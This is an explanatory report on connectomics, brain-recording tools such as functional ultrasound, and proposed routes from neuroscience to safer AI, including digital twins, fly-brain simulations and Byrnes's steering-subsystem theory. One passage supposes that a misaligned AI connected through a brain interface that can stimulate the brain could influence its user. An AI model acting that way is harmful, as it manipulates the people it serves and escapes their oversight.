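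Ngai writes that the answer to IARPA's original question is now "closer to 'yes,'" but the evidence in his essay doesn't really support this. He describes new findings about cell types and inhibition and expects the work to inform future AI models, but he doesn't name an AI system that is better because of it. Researchers have used the data to build useful models of the visual cortex, but those are models of a brain rather than better AI systems. Ten years after IARPA set out to improve AI, MICrONS has produced the map it promised but not yet the improvement. This is only one case, and its timing was unlucky, since AI developers made enormous progress without it over the same decade. But it is the closest anyone has come to testing whether brain maps lead to better AI, and it suggests that using a map to improve AI is harder than making the map.

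Mapping the complete brain of a female fly took about 11 years. Davi Bock's laboratory began the project at Janelia in 2013, according to the University of Vermont, where Bock now works. His team published the images in 2018, and the FlyWire consortium published the finished wiring diagram in 2024, so reconstruction took longer than imaging. The map has about 50 million synapses, according to the university. At the $70,000 a year implied by Wellcome's estimate, the 33 person-years of proofreading would have cost about $2.3 million. This is surprisingly little, but it leaves out imaging, software and the scientists' own time.

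The male fly map came out in September 2026. Janelia describes it as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system, and all of it is proofread. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. This is true of complete maps, but the partial MICrONS map has about ten times as many synapses as the female fly's whole brain.

The map of the second fly used software, expertise and cell-type labels that were not available for the first. The second map also lets biologists now compare a male brain with a female one neuron by neuron. With only one map, nobody can tell whether an unusual connection is typical of the species or specific to that animal.

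The two fly maps are the best results in connectomics so far, and neither is a clear example of what an FRO or a government programme can do. Janelia, the permanent institute that took the images for both, belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation with a large endowment, so it can keep a team of engineers and proofreaders together indefinitely. University groups in Cambridge, Princeton and Vermont then led the work on the female brain, and Google supplied software for the male one.

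**The Human Brain Project** is the usual cautionary example for large neuroscience programmes. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in a 2009 talk that scientists could build a detailed simulation of the human brain within ten years. The EU chose the project as one of its flagships in 2013, with hopes of spending around €1 billion over a decade.

Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against it in July 2014. Many thought a simulation was premature because nobody had the data to tell whether it was right. They also objected to the leadership, which had just dropped much of the research on cognition from the core project. The European Commission and the project's leaders agreed to mediation, and in 2015 a committee under Wolfgang Marquardt largely sided with the critics. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations, and that the people who allocated the money also received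 some of it. Markram lost control, and the project became a provider of tools and data.

By the time it ended in September 2023, the project had produced an online research platform called EBRAINS, detailed human brain atlases, and computers modelled loosely on neurons. Scientists use all of these, but the EU had funded the project to produce something else, and a project designed from the start to make atlases would probably have spent the money differently.

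BRAIN CONNECTS avoids the worst of these problems. Peer reviewers and the NIH decide who gets the money, no single scientist is in charge, and the centres have targets in cubic millimetres that outsiders can check.

Four famous projects are a small sample, and people tend to forget less famous ones that failed. The fly teams and MICrONS each succeeded in mapping a particular piece of tissue. The Human Brain Project promised a simulation that depended on knowledge nobody had, and MICrONS had a second goal with the same problem. Neither of those goals was met. If this pattern holds, a well-funded programme has a good chance of producing a mouse connectome eventually. There is much less reason to expect success from a programme that promises principles for safer AI.

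### Many small maps or one big one

When the MICrONS papers came out, Bock, who had worked on the fly, said of a whole mouse map, "It's totally doable, and I think it's worth doing" (University of Vermont, *Bock Comments on 3D Mouse Brain Map in New York Times Article*). But by October 2026, according to The Transmitter, he did not want to find another "Mount Everest" to climb and planned to spend the next part of his career making smaller, comparative maps for scientists who lack the equipment.

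The NSF is giving Bock and his partners $19 million over five years to build a national neuroscience observatory. About $16 million goes to Bock's team in Vermont and $3 million to the University of California San Diego, which will help to prepare samples and process data, according to Flavin (2026), in *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*. Researchers will bring their own questions, such as how learning changes a brain's wiring, how a shark's eye works and how a parasite gets into the brain (University of Vermont, *UVM Launches $19 Million National Observatory to Unlock Secrets of Neurobiology*). Bock says he had used his earlier equipment on only one type of problem.

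Flavin also lists mouse brains and eventually the human brain among the observatory's subjects. Given the budget and Bock's plans, this must mean pieces of those brains.

The scientific case for many small maps is strong. To find out what changes in the brain when an animal learns something, researchers need to compare several animals that have learned it with several that have not. A single map of one mouse, however large, cannot answer that question. Small maps also spread the risk. If a stain fails or slices go missing, the team loses a few weeks of work rather than five years.

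The weakness of these small maps is that long axons leave the block, so the map doesn't show where many of the inputs come from. This matters a great deal for the circuits that interest AI safety researchers, because reward signals spread very widely. A small map could cover their source or a few of their targets, but not the whole system.

For alignment research, the best compromise may be something like the Allen Institute's plan, which combines a coarse map of a large part of the brain with fine maps of selected pieces. For Marblestone and Payne's comparison of reward circuits across species, five partial maps might be more useful than one complete map of a mouse brain, and they would be far cheaper. But a coarse map helps only if researchers can follow the important axons, and at 120 nanometres they would lose many of the thin ones.

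NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (June 2026) reported that Janelia, another leader in fly research, is shifting from flies to *Danionella*, a tiny fish so transparent that scientists can watch its whole brain at work. Janelia's leaders expect the number of scientists on the project to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, calls it "a big, risky bet". The people with the most experience finishing connectomes have therefore mostly chosen other work, which leaves the mouse connectome to the two NIH centres, Google and E11 Bio.

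### What a programme can do that an FRO cannot, and the reverse

A large programme can back several rival methods at once, whereas an FRO has to choose one and hire people for it. In MICrONS, IARPA funded three teams, and only one produced the map. A donor who had picked a single team in 2016 could easily have picked one of the others. BRAIN CONNECTS has spread its money over electron microscopy, genetic barcodes, X-rays and MRI, so it does not depend on any one of them.

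Programmes also have access to things that a team of 30 people can't easily get, including donated human brains, monkeys, giant magnets and long-term data archives. If a whole mouse map costs several hundred million dollars, only a government or an exceptionally rich donor can pay for it.

An FRO's main advantage is that everyone works for one employer. Samuel's imaging project alone involves Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, each with its own staff and priorities. An FRO's chief executive can move people from software to chemistry in a week if the gels are delaying the project. An FRO that raises its full budget at the start is also safe from congressional budget cuts, at least for its five years.

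An FRO can also start sooner. Scientists who applied to BRAIN CONNECTS by the July 2026 deadline cannot start before April 2027, a wait of at least nine months, and the NIH has recently been slow. FROs face delays too, while they look for a donor.

For AI safety, the most important difference may be that an FRO has more freedom to choose its goal. The NIH has to justify BRAIN CONNECTS by its value for treating brain disorders. Its call for proposals concentrates on mice, monkeys and humans, and accepts other species only to test methods that would work more widely. A proposal to map the brains of prairie voles and naked mole-rats because their social instincts might inspire safer AI would probably not qualify, but an FRO could do this work if it found a funder.

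This evidence doesn't show which model is faster. In about five years, the MICrONS team recorded, imaged and released a cubic millimetre, while E11 Bio has released a hundredth of that in a similar time. But IARPA spent about $100 million on MICrONS, and the winning team used electron microscopy, which was already well established, whereas E11 Bio had to invent most of its method. A better comparison will be possible in 2028, when the Harvard and Allen centres are due to finish and E11 Bio should have either released a much larger volume or explained why it hasn't.

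The two models can also be combined, as they are at the Allen Institute, a nonprofit that runs large engineering teams and receives the bigger of the two centre grants. Any nonprofit, including E11 Bio, can apply to the current BRAIN CONNECTS call. If the NIH splits its $10 million evenly, an award would be worth roughly $2 million to $3 million in the first year. If it won, E11 Bio would have to share its code with the other teams and report results on their common measures, which would finally allow a direct comparison between PRISM and the best electron microscopy. It could not pass any of the money to its partners at the Crick in London, because the NIH no longer allows payments to foreign partners under calls like this one. The Crick could still help for free.

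## Organizations building tools to observe living brains

BRAIN CONNECTS and E11 Bio both map dead tissue, so neither can show what a circuit does. For example, a connectome of the reward circuits that Marblestone and Payne want to map might show that certain cells deep in a mother's brain send fibres to a region that drives parenting, but it could not show whether those cells fire when she hears her pups, when she reaches them or when she fails to. A developer who wanted to copy the reward signal would need to know that, which requires recording from a living animal.

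Convergent Research has launched two FROs that build tools for observing living brains. Forest Neurotech, which started in California in 2023, uses ultrasound to follow activity across large parts of the human brain. Meridial, which started in London in 2026, aims to watch synapses form and disappear in living animals. Forest has the longer record, but it is complicated because all three of its founders have since started companies.

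### How functional ultrasound works

An ordinary medical ultrasound scan sweeps a narrow beam of sound through the body, building the picture line by line. Functional ultrasound instead sends out flat waves that reach the whole imaging plane at once, so a single pulse gives a whole picture (Mineault, 2026, *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*). Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres per second. An echo from 5 centimetres down makes its 10-centimetre round trip in about 67 microseconds, so a scanner could in theory send 15,000 pulses a second. In practice, it combines pulses sent at several angles into one cleaner image, and still produces more than 1,000 images a second.

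Red blood cells scatter some of the sound back, and their overlapping echoes produce a grainy texture called speckle. This speckle shifts as the cells move, while the speckle from solid tissue hardly changes. Software measures how much each point in the picture flickers over time, which indicates how much blood is there and how fast it is moving. Mineault compares this to filming the Brooklyn Bridge at night with a high-speed camera, where the water shimmers and the bridge does not. If the camera shakes, everything flickers, and head movement can spoil a recording in the same way.

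Active neurons use energy, nearby blood vessels widen, and extra blood arrives shortly afterwards. Researchers infer from the extra blood that the neurons were active. Functional MRI, the standard way to image activity in the human brain, relies on the same response, but its signal changes by only a few percent, compared with up to 20 percent for ultrasound, and it needs a very large magnet.

Functional ultrasound produces a new activity map every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the lag in blood flow limits its actual time resolution to 1 to 2 seconds, according to Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*. A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, so the method can show that a region became active during a task, but not the order in which its cells fired.

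| | Electrodes in current brain implants | Functional ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Electrical pulses from nearby neurons | Changes in blood flow and volume |
| Depth | A few millimetres | Many centimetres |
| Finest detail | Single neurons | About 100 microns |
| Precision in time | About a millisecond | 1–2 seconds |

The table makes ultrasound look slightly better than it is, because ultrasound can't achieve its best depth and its best resolution at the same time. Resolution depends on wavelength. The figure of 100 microns is based on a frequency of 18 megahertz, near the top of the clinical range, where the wavelength is about 83 microns. But tissue absorbs higher frequencies faster, so scans of deep regions need lower ones. At 5 megahertz, the wavelength is 300 microns.

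Even a resolution of 100 microns is coarse compared with a connectome. A human brain has about 66,000 neurons per cubic millimetre on average, so functional ultrasound gives a single number for about 66 neurons in a cube 100 microns on a side, or about 1,800 in a 300-micron cube.

The larger practical obstacle is the skull, which ultrasound does not easily penetrate. Most of the impressive human results come from people whose skulls surgeons had already opened. Mineault describes recordings made during brain surgery and from a patient with a skull implant that lets sound through. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, published by the startup Aleph in June 2026, presents a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken with the skull intact. Aleph also released the data and code. But the image relies on tiny bubbles in the bloodstream and shows where the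 vessels are. It is harder to use ultrasound through the skull to track second-by-second changes in blood flow.

### Forest Neurotech's device

Forest grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology and launched in October 2023, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Sumner Norman, who became chief executive, founded it with Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman. In March 2024 Convergent Research announced that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had committed $14 million. Other donors included James Fickel, who also supports E11 Bio.

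Forest Neurotech's main product is Forest 1, a scanner smaller than a car's key fob. It uses chips from Butterfly, which makes hand-held ultrasound devices. Forest Neurotech describes it as a research tool that can both image activity and stimulate the brain, from the surface to deep structures. Stimulation focuses low-intensity sound on a target, which changes how neurons there behave. A device that can both image and stimulate could in principle detect an abnormal pattern of activity, respond with stimulation and check the result.

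Forest's aims are mostly medical. Convergent Research's 2024 announcement mentions seizures and severe depression, and Convergent's *Forest Neurotech* describes a platform for "brain apps", in which one device could treat new conditions through software updates. That would be a large improvement on today's implants, which surgeons usually place in one region for one purpose.

There is little evidence so far that it works in patients. BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an industry database, mentions that Forest has been studying miniature ultrasound in a UK safety trial. No results from the trial appear to be public. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that Forest has presented results showing that its device measures much deeper into the brain than electrodes do. The extra depth is welcome but expected from the physics of ultrasound.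 It would be more informative to know whether Forest 1's recordings can predict something useful about a patient, such as who will respond to a treatment.

### How Merge Labs came out of Forest

Merge Labs launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the technology entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others. It aims to build a brain-computer interface, a device that lets people control computers with their thoughts, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Norman and Aflalo moved from Forest to become co-founders. The other co-founders are the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro, the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Altman as taking part in a personal capacity.

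It is hard to tell how much of Merge came from Forest. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that Merge began as an internal project at Forest. Core Memory gives a more complicated history, in which Norman was already thinking about a startup when its reporter put him in touch with Altman around September 2024, less than a year after Forest's launch. Blania, Altman and Herbig had been interviewing brain-interface scientists and had concluded that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted. Much of the early technology came from Shapiro's university laboratory. Both accounts could be true, but Forest deserves less of the credit in Core Memory's.

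Merge also plans to go beyond Forest's work by putting engineered proteins into neurons that would make the cells' activity detectable by ultrasound. If that works, researchers would no longer have to infer activity from blood flow. But delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy, and Core Memory reports that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making a dose for one adult would also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

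Merge Labs has published no date for clinical trials and says it plans to "think in decades rather than years", according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, also puts the technology decades away.

Biederman, Forest's third founder, started a competing company, Bridge Neurotech, in 2026 and announced $13.5 million in funding in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Bridge wants to read brain activity through the skull with a wearable device, using AI to decode the signals. Like Forest, it uses Butterfly's chips. Its first human study is recruiting healthy adults in California and people with certain kinds of skull implant, so it should help show how much the skull degrades the signal.

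When Merge launched, it said that Forest would continue operating, according to AiNews' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces*. Forest became Arbor Neuroscience in September 2026, as Inside BCI's *Arbor Neuroscience CEO Philip Sabes tells Shanghai BCI symposium that prediction is the neuromodulation bottleneck* (2026) reports. Its chief executive, Philip Sabes, was a founding scientist of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Sabes argues that doctors who stimulate the brain currently "poke and hope" because they can't predict how a patient will respond, and he wants Arbor to make those predictions. It is unclear whether Arbor is still a nonprofit.

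### What the donors paid for

Forest is a success by Convergent's own standards. Marblestone and Gamick list startups among the exits that FROs should plan for, and Marblestone wants people to judge FROs partly by the companies they lead to. Merge raised about a quarter of a billion dollars, which is 18 times Schmidt's $14 million, nearly two-thirds of what Convergent has secured for all its FROs since 2021, and more than the whole BRAIN Initiative will receive in 2027 if its base funding stays flat. If donors took a risky technology to the point where investors would put in that much, they got remarkable value.

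The less flattering reading is that donors paid for the risky early years, and the people who learned most from them then took that knowledge to private companies. Norman and Aflalo launched Merge 27 months after Forest began, about halfway through an FRO's usual lifespan and before any trial results had been published. One of Merge's main investors is an AI company whose chief executive co-founded Merge.

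How much Forest mattered depends largely on what investors would have done without it. FROs are supposed to take on work that is not profitable enough for a startup. Investors put $252 million into a closely related startup two years later, so either Forest had changed their minds or the funding gap was never as large as Forest's founders thought. Altman's involvement makes this harder to judge, because he had been pursuing a new kind of brain interface for years and might well have funded Shapiro's work anyway. Bridge, Biederman's new company, is better evidence of Forest's influence, because he led the work on Forest's miniature scanner and Bridge is building a closely related device.

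It also matters what other scientists got from Forest. In 2024 Convergent promised that Forest would share its tools, research and discoveries with them. Convergent's page on Forest still describes this as a plan and doesn't mention Merge. Marblestone and Gamick's general account of exits came out in autumn 2025, before Merge launched. Convergent does not appear to have published an account of the Merge spinout, including whether Merge licensed anything from Forest, what Forest received in return, or whether the donors had a say.

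Convergent was close enough to Forest to know about this, since Foresight Institute's *Career counseling with Anastasia Gamick* lists Convergent's president as a member of Forest's board. The OpenAI Foundation also donates to Convergent, so organizations with OpenAI's name support both Forest's parent and the company that came out of Forest. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and scientists are free to change jobs. But only the commercial success is well documented, not the public good, which is awkward for a model that asks donors to pay for public goods. Publishing the terms and the results of the UK trial would do much to settle the matter.

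### Meridial and synapses that change

Meridial works at a much finer scale. It is building a microscope system to map synapses in living animals and follow them over time, with an initial £14 million from ARIA. ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) contrasts this with existing connectomes, which are static snapshots.

A connectome records a brain at one moment, so it can miss much of what changes over time. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses on Monday, and by Friday it has lost 100 and grown 100 new ones. Connectomes from one animal killed on Monday and another killed on Friday would show the same total, but would differ in thousands of other ways because they came from different animals. To find the effect of learning between those days, researchers would have to compare many animals and hope that the average difference stood out. If they could follow the same synapses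 in the same animal, they could see which ones changed and relate each change to what the animal had just experienced.

Scientists can already track connections between brain cells in living animals on a small scale. FindATrial's *How connections between brain cells form and change in the living brain* summarizes an NIH-funded project at MIT that uses laser microscopy to follow individual synapses on single neurons in mice over several days. Meridial wants to track connections across whole circuits, including long-range connections, over longer periods.

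This is a hard optical problem because electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both need dead tissue, and an ordinary light microscope cannot resolve the gap in a synapse. Meridial will probably have to infer connections from labelled molecules or larger structures nearby, and may need to check them afterwards against an electron microscopy map of the same tissue. Long-range connections are even harder to identify because light scatters in the brain and the two ends of an axon may be many millimetres apart.

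Meridial has not published milestones that would let outsiders judge its progress. Convergent Research's *Meridial and Echo Labs aim to build new scientific infrastructure* (2026) commits Meridial to developing and operating a working platform "over its funded period", but doesn't give the length of that period, a number of synapses or a date. The lack of detail fits Convergent's preference for flexible goals, and Meridial launched only in April 2026. But the NIH's mouse centres have targets in cubic millimetres, and Meridial could easily state a similar target, such as following 10,000 synapses for a month.

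### Medical tools with some use for AI safety

None of these organizations presents its work as AI safety research. Convergent Research's *Meridial* gives its purpose as improving drug development for central nervous system disorders. Arbor wants to improve brain stimulation. Bridge and Merge are building brain interfaces, and Merge plans to start with patients before selling to everyone else.

Merge has the closest ties to AI, but those ties are about using AI rather than making it safe. OpenAI wrote that brain interfaces will give people a "natural, human-centered way" to interact with AI, and it will work with Merge on AI models for science. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* that Altman has said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. Blania told Core Memory that such a device is as important as artificial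 general intelligence, because it would let people use very capable AI to be more creative and understand more.

That may be a good reason to build one, but a faster connection to an AI system does not improve the system's goals. If the system is misaligned, a device that can also stimulate the brain could make matters worse by giving the system a new way to influence its user.

Functional ultrasound could still help alignment research indirectly. It may eventually record from structures deep in the human brain, including those involved in reward, while people make moral or social choices. Researchers could use this data, which mice can't provide, to train models of human brain activity. But the blood-flow signal averages the activity of dozens or thousands of neurons. In the hypothalamus, a small region that controls many basic drives, neurons that promote hunger sit among neurons that suppress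 it. If one group became more active as the other became less so, the blood flow might hardly change. Functional ultrasound would therefore miss the part of the brain's design that Marblestone and Payne most want to copy.

Meridial's tool is scientifically more relevant to AI, although its stated purpose is further from it. Brains turn reward signals into lasting behaviour through the rules by which synapses change, which connectomes leave out. AI developers face a similar problem when they try to make training change a model's goals as well as its behaviour. A record of which synapses changed after which rewards would be direct evidence of how the brain handles this problem. To get that record, researchers would need to combine Meridial's microscope with cell-by-cell recordings of the reward signals, in structures much deeper than light microscopes easily reach. Neither Forest nor Meridial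 set out to make those recordings.

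## From brain data to safer AI: the proposed routes and the evidence for them

Before a wiring map of a vole's brain can help an AI developer, someone has to work out which features of the brain make an animal cooperative or hard to fool, and then reproduce them in software. The fullest account of how this might work is the 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, in which Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals. They sort safety problems into three kinds: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people mean) and assurance (checking that it works as intended).

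### The roadmap's eight proposals

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Build digital twins of senses such as vision, find out why they are hard to fool, and give AI the same features | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train a model on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then run it in a virtual body | All three, by copying a whole mind |
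| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain cell by cell from its connectome and recordings | All three, by copying a whole mind |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Scale up psychologists' models of human reasoning, in separate parts that people can inspect | Mainly assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Train AI to match human brain activity as well as to give right answers | Specification, robustness |
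| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train AI in stages that imitate evolution, to build in guardrails | Specification |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what the brain rewards and penalizes as it learns | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Study the insides of AI systems with methods developed for neurons | Assurance |

Only the third proposal has to start from a connectome, although wiring maps could help with several others. Many of the rest need far more recordings of brain activity and behaviour than exist now. The team wants a coordinated body to build the tools and datasets, and suggests a national laboratory, an FRO, a research nonprofit or an ambitious startup. It would leave the proposals that mainly need new ideas to ordinary university research. This division fits Convergent's test for an FRO. It also suits the two team members who work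 with FROs, Marblestone and Payne, although an FRO is only one of the four options suggested.

Interpretability is the proposed route most likely to have helped already. Mineault and colleagues count interpretability methods inspired by neuroscience among the few cases in which brain research has improved AI safety. But those methods relied on existing neuroscience, so they give little support to the argument for faster brain mapping. That argument depends mainly on three other routes: copying the robustness of animal vision, simulating whole brains, and finding the circuits behind social motives.

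### Making machine vision as robust as an animal's

To build a digital twin of a visual system, researchers show an animal thousands of images and record how thousands of its neurons respond. They then train a neural network on these pairs of images and responses. One part of the network, the core, turns each image into a set of features. A second part, the readout, weights those features differently for each neuron to predict how strongly that neuron will fire. The twin predicts responses to images the animal never saw.

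This step works well. Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies and found that accuracy rises with recording time *t* along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, *a* and *c* are fitted to the data, and accuracy is the share of a neuron's response, excluding random noise, that the model predicts. The team estimates that reaching 80 percent accuracy takes about 3 hours of recording in a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in a later visual area of the macaque. A single session with the best electrodes lasts three or four hours. These are best-case figures, since most of the studies tested their models on images similar to those used in training.

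A good core cuts the recording time needed for each new mouse. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a model of mouse visual cortex with a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With this core, they needed 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse to match what had taken 76 minutes without it. They also applied the model to the MICrONS data, so researchers can compare each neuron's predicted behaviour with its wiring.

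But cores need a great deal of data. In one mouse dataset, Mineault and colleagues estimate *a* at 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data for the readout therefore takes roughly 200 times as much for the core (2<sup>1.13/0.15</sup>). No single laboratory will record that much, so pooling data across many animals is a sensible job for an FRO or a large programme.

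The harder step is getting the robustness into an AI system. The direct test would be to train a network on a large scale purely to imitate brain data and then attack it, but Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried this. Four teams had instead added brain data from between 102 and about 8,000 neurons to the training of ordinary image classifiers, and reported accuracy gains of 9 to 37 percent on distorted or deliberately deceptive images.

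Those gains look better than they are, because the teams mostly compared their networks with unprotected ones. Developers already have a defence called adversarial training, in which they generate deceptive images and train the network to classify them correctly. Mineault and colleagues ran the fairer comparison, against adversarial training, on a toy problem in which student networks learned in different ways from a robust network that stood in for the brain.

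| How the student learned | Accuracy under attack (smallest dataset) |
|---|---|
| From the teacher's answers only | 45% |
| From its answers and internal activity | 62% |
| By adversarial training | 68% |

Combining the last two methods beat adversarial training alone by at most 1 percent. The team notes that a developer would otherwise have to double the computing for the same gain, so even 1 percent could be worth having on a large training run. But the toy "brain" provided unlimited, noise-free data. When the team added noise in a second test, on small photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy, although a digital twin might help by predicting what the response would be without the noise.

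Marblestone is keen on the related idea of training AI to predict human brain activity alongside its normal task. He told Patel that developers would already be doing this if every phone were also a brain scanner. This is plausible, but it means the benefit depends on another large advance in brain recording.

None of this has yet made a deployed AI system safer. The evidence comes from small neural networks used in research, and Mineault and colleagues call the direct path from neural data to robustness "rather narrow". They would like someone to record brain responses to the deceptive images themselves, which existing datasets lack. That experiment would cost less than mapping a connectome and would show whether the path is worth following. Even if it is, a better visual system would not fix the similar weaknesses attackers have found in language models and game-playing programs.

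### Simulating a brain from its wiring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why a simulated human brain might be a safer route to advanced AI than the alternatives: people have long experience of understanding human minds, the simulation would inherit human values, and it would need so much equipment that everybody could anticipate it. Mineault and colleagues raise an objection to each. A mind running at many times human speed might be hard to follow, human values include a desire for power, and early simulations could speed up the development of later ones. They add that a simulation only has to be safer than the other options. Participants in a workshop they cite rated simulation as the neuroscience route with the largest potential effect on AI safety, but also as the least feasible.

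A simulation needs the connectome, the effect of each synapse and how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Nearly all the recent evidence that this can work comes from the fruit fly, starting with two models from 2024.

The first covers the whole brain, but its neurons are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The modellers set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses between the two neurons, and used the predicted chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

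The second model covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion-vision pathway. Researchers took its connections from the map and trained its remaining parameters on a visual task. The trained model predicted the activity of real neurons across the pathway.

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected both models to a virtual fly body and said it had "uploaded" a fly. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. But according to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking. The brain model steers these controllers through a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and the company chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The visual model barely influences what the fly does.

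Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. Her team attached a worm's 302-neuron connectome to a fly's body and trained the connection between them until the fly walked, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a fly's body can walk with a worm's connectome, realistic walking is no evidence that a brain model is right. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the point and said he might prefer to call the company's fly a digital twin.

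The published reviews of *The digital sphinx* agree with the warning but criticize the experiment because the team didn't check whether a random network would do just as well. Worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have contributed something useful to walking. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) trains a controller built on the fly's connectome and does compare it with rewired and random networks.

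A stronger test came in October, when Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord without training any part of the model (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). They kept the settings of the 2024 whole-brain model and linked the network to a virtual body with two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Twenty simulated flies then searched for 32 odour sources behind walls in nine arenas.

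| Version | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring, with the same number and signs of connections for each neuron | 5.80 |
| Real wiring with the mushroom body (a learning centre) disabled | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The shuffled version is the kind of control that *The digital sphinx* lacked. It shows that the particular pattern of connections matters, which is the best evidence so far that a connectome contains a good deal of an animal's behaviour. When the team replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses off, the fly found only 2 percent of the sources, so the network was also responding to smell.

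The team also added a learning rule in which dopamine weakens certain synapses. Biologists already knew this mechanism from experiments on flies, and it did not come from the map. After training, the simulated fly avoided an odour it had previously approached. This is a simple version of what interests alignment researchers, a reward signal that produces a lasting change in behaviour.

The simulation also seems to be unfaithful to a real fly. When the legs on one side get a stronger signal, the virtual fly turns away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. In tests without the virtual body, the team checked 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, using criteria it wrote down in advance. Seven passed fully, four passed with reservations and four failed.

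Moving from simulating fly brains to simulating mammal brains depends more on data than on computing. Detailed models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons take about 500 core-hours to simulate one second of brain activity, according to Mineault and colleagues, so a mouse brain would take roughly a million core-hours. But other groups have already simulated networks the size of a human brain using simple model neurons. The data are harder to get. Nobody can measure the physiology of every cell, so researchers would have to infer it from each cell's appearance in the map.

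No fly simulation has affected the safety of an AI system, and there was little reason to expect one to. The argument for this route is that a simulated human would share human values, which a simulated fly does not have. Most of the benefit would therefore come only when a simulation becomes humanlike.

### Finding the circuits behind social motives

The third route is the most closely connected to alignment and comes mainly from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds up knowledge over a lifetime, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which is mostly innate. The steering subsystem provides the rewards and punishments that determine which desires the learning subsystem develops.

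Evolution could not hard-wire a wish for a colleague's respect in the way it could hard-wire a fear of small dark things that scuttle, because genes could not specify in advance what a colleague would be. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explained the idea to Patel with a spider. When something scuttles towards a person, innate circuits make them flinch. A predictor in the learning subsystem then learns to associate the flinch with whatever was active just before it, such as the concept of a spider. Before long the word "spider" is enough to set off the predictor, and the steering subsystem can use its output to generate rewards or punishments. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, and that some of them connect innate social reactions to learned ideas such as friend or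 status.

If this is right, researchers could list the brain's innate signals, find out what triggers each one and design a similar reward system for AI. Developers could then make an AI care about people, rather than merely act as if it does.

In Asterisk, Marblestone reviews the evidence for the theory:

- A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory puts the innate machinery.
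- Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolated animals seek company.
- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a tutor's song. The birds therefore reward themselves using something they have learned.
- Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that even simple brains use many separate teaching signals.

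These findings fit Byrnes's theory, but none of them is a direct observation of a Thought Assessor. The hypothalamus also controls hunger, temperature and much else, so it might need many cell types even if Byrnes is wrong. Marblestone himself describes the theory's details as far from validated.

A connectome would help because the steering subsystem seems to consist of hundreds of specialized circuits. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, says that scientists mostly study the few with medical uses, such as those for hunger. A map would cover all the circuits at once. It would also settle basic questions that Marblestone says nobody can answer now, such as how many kinds of reward signal a mammal has. Byrnes cautions that researchers would still need to do a lot of interpretation and follow-up experiments.

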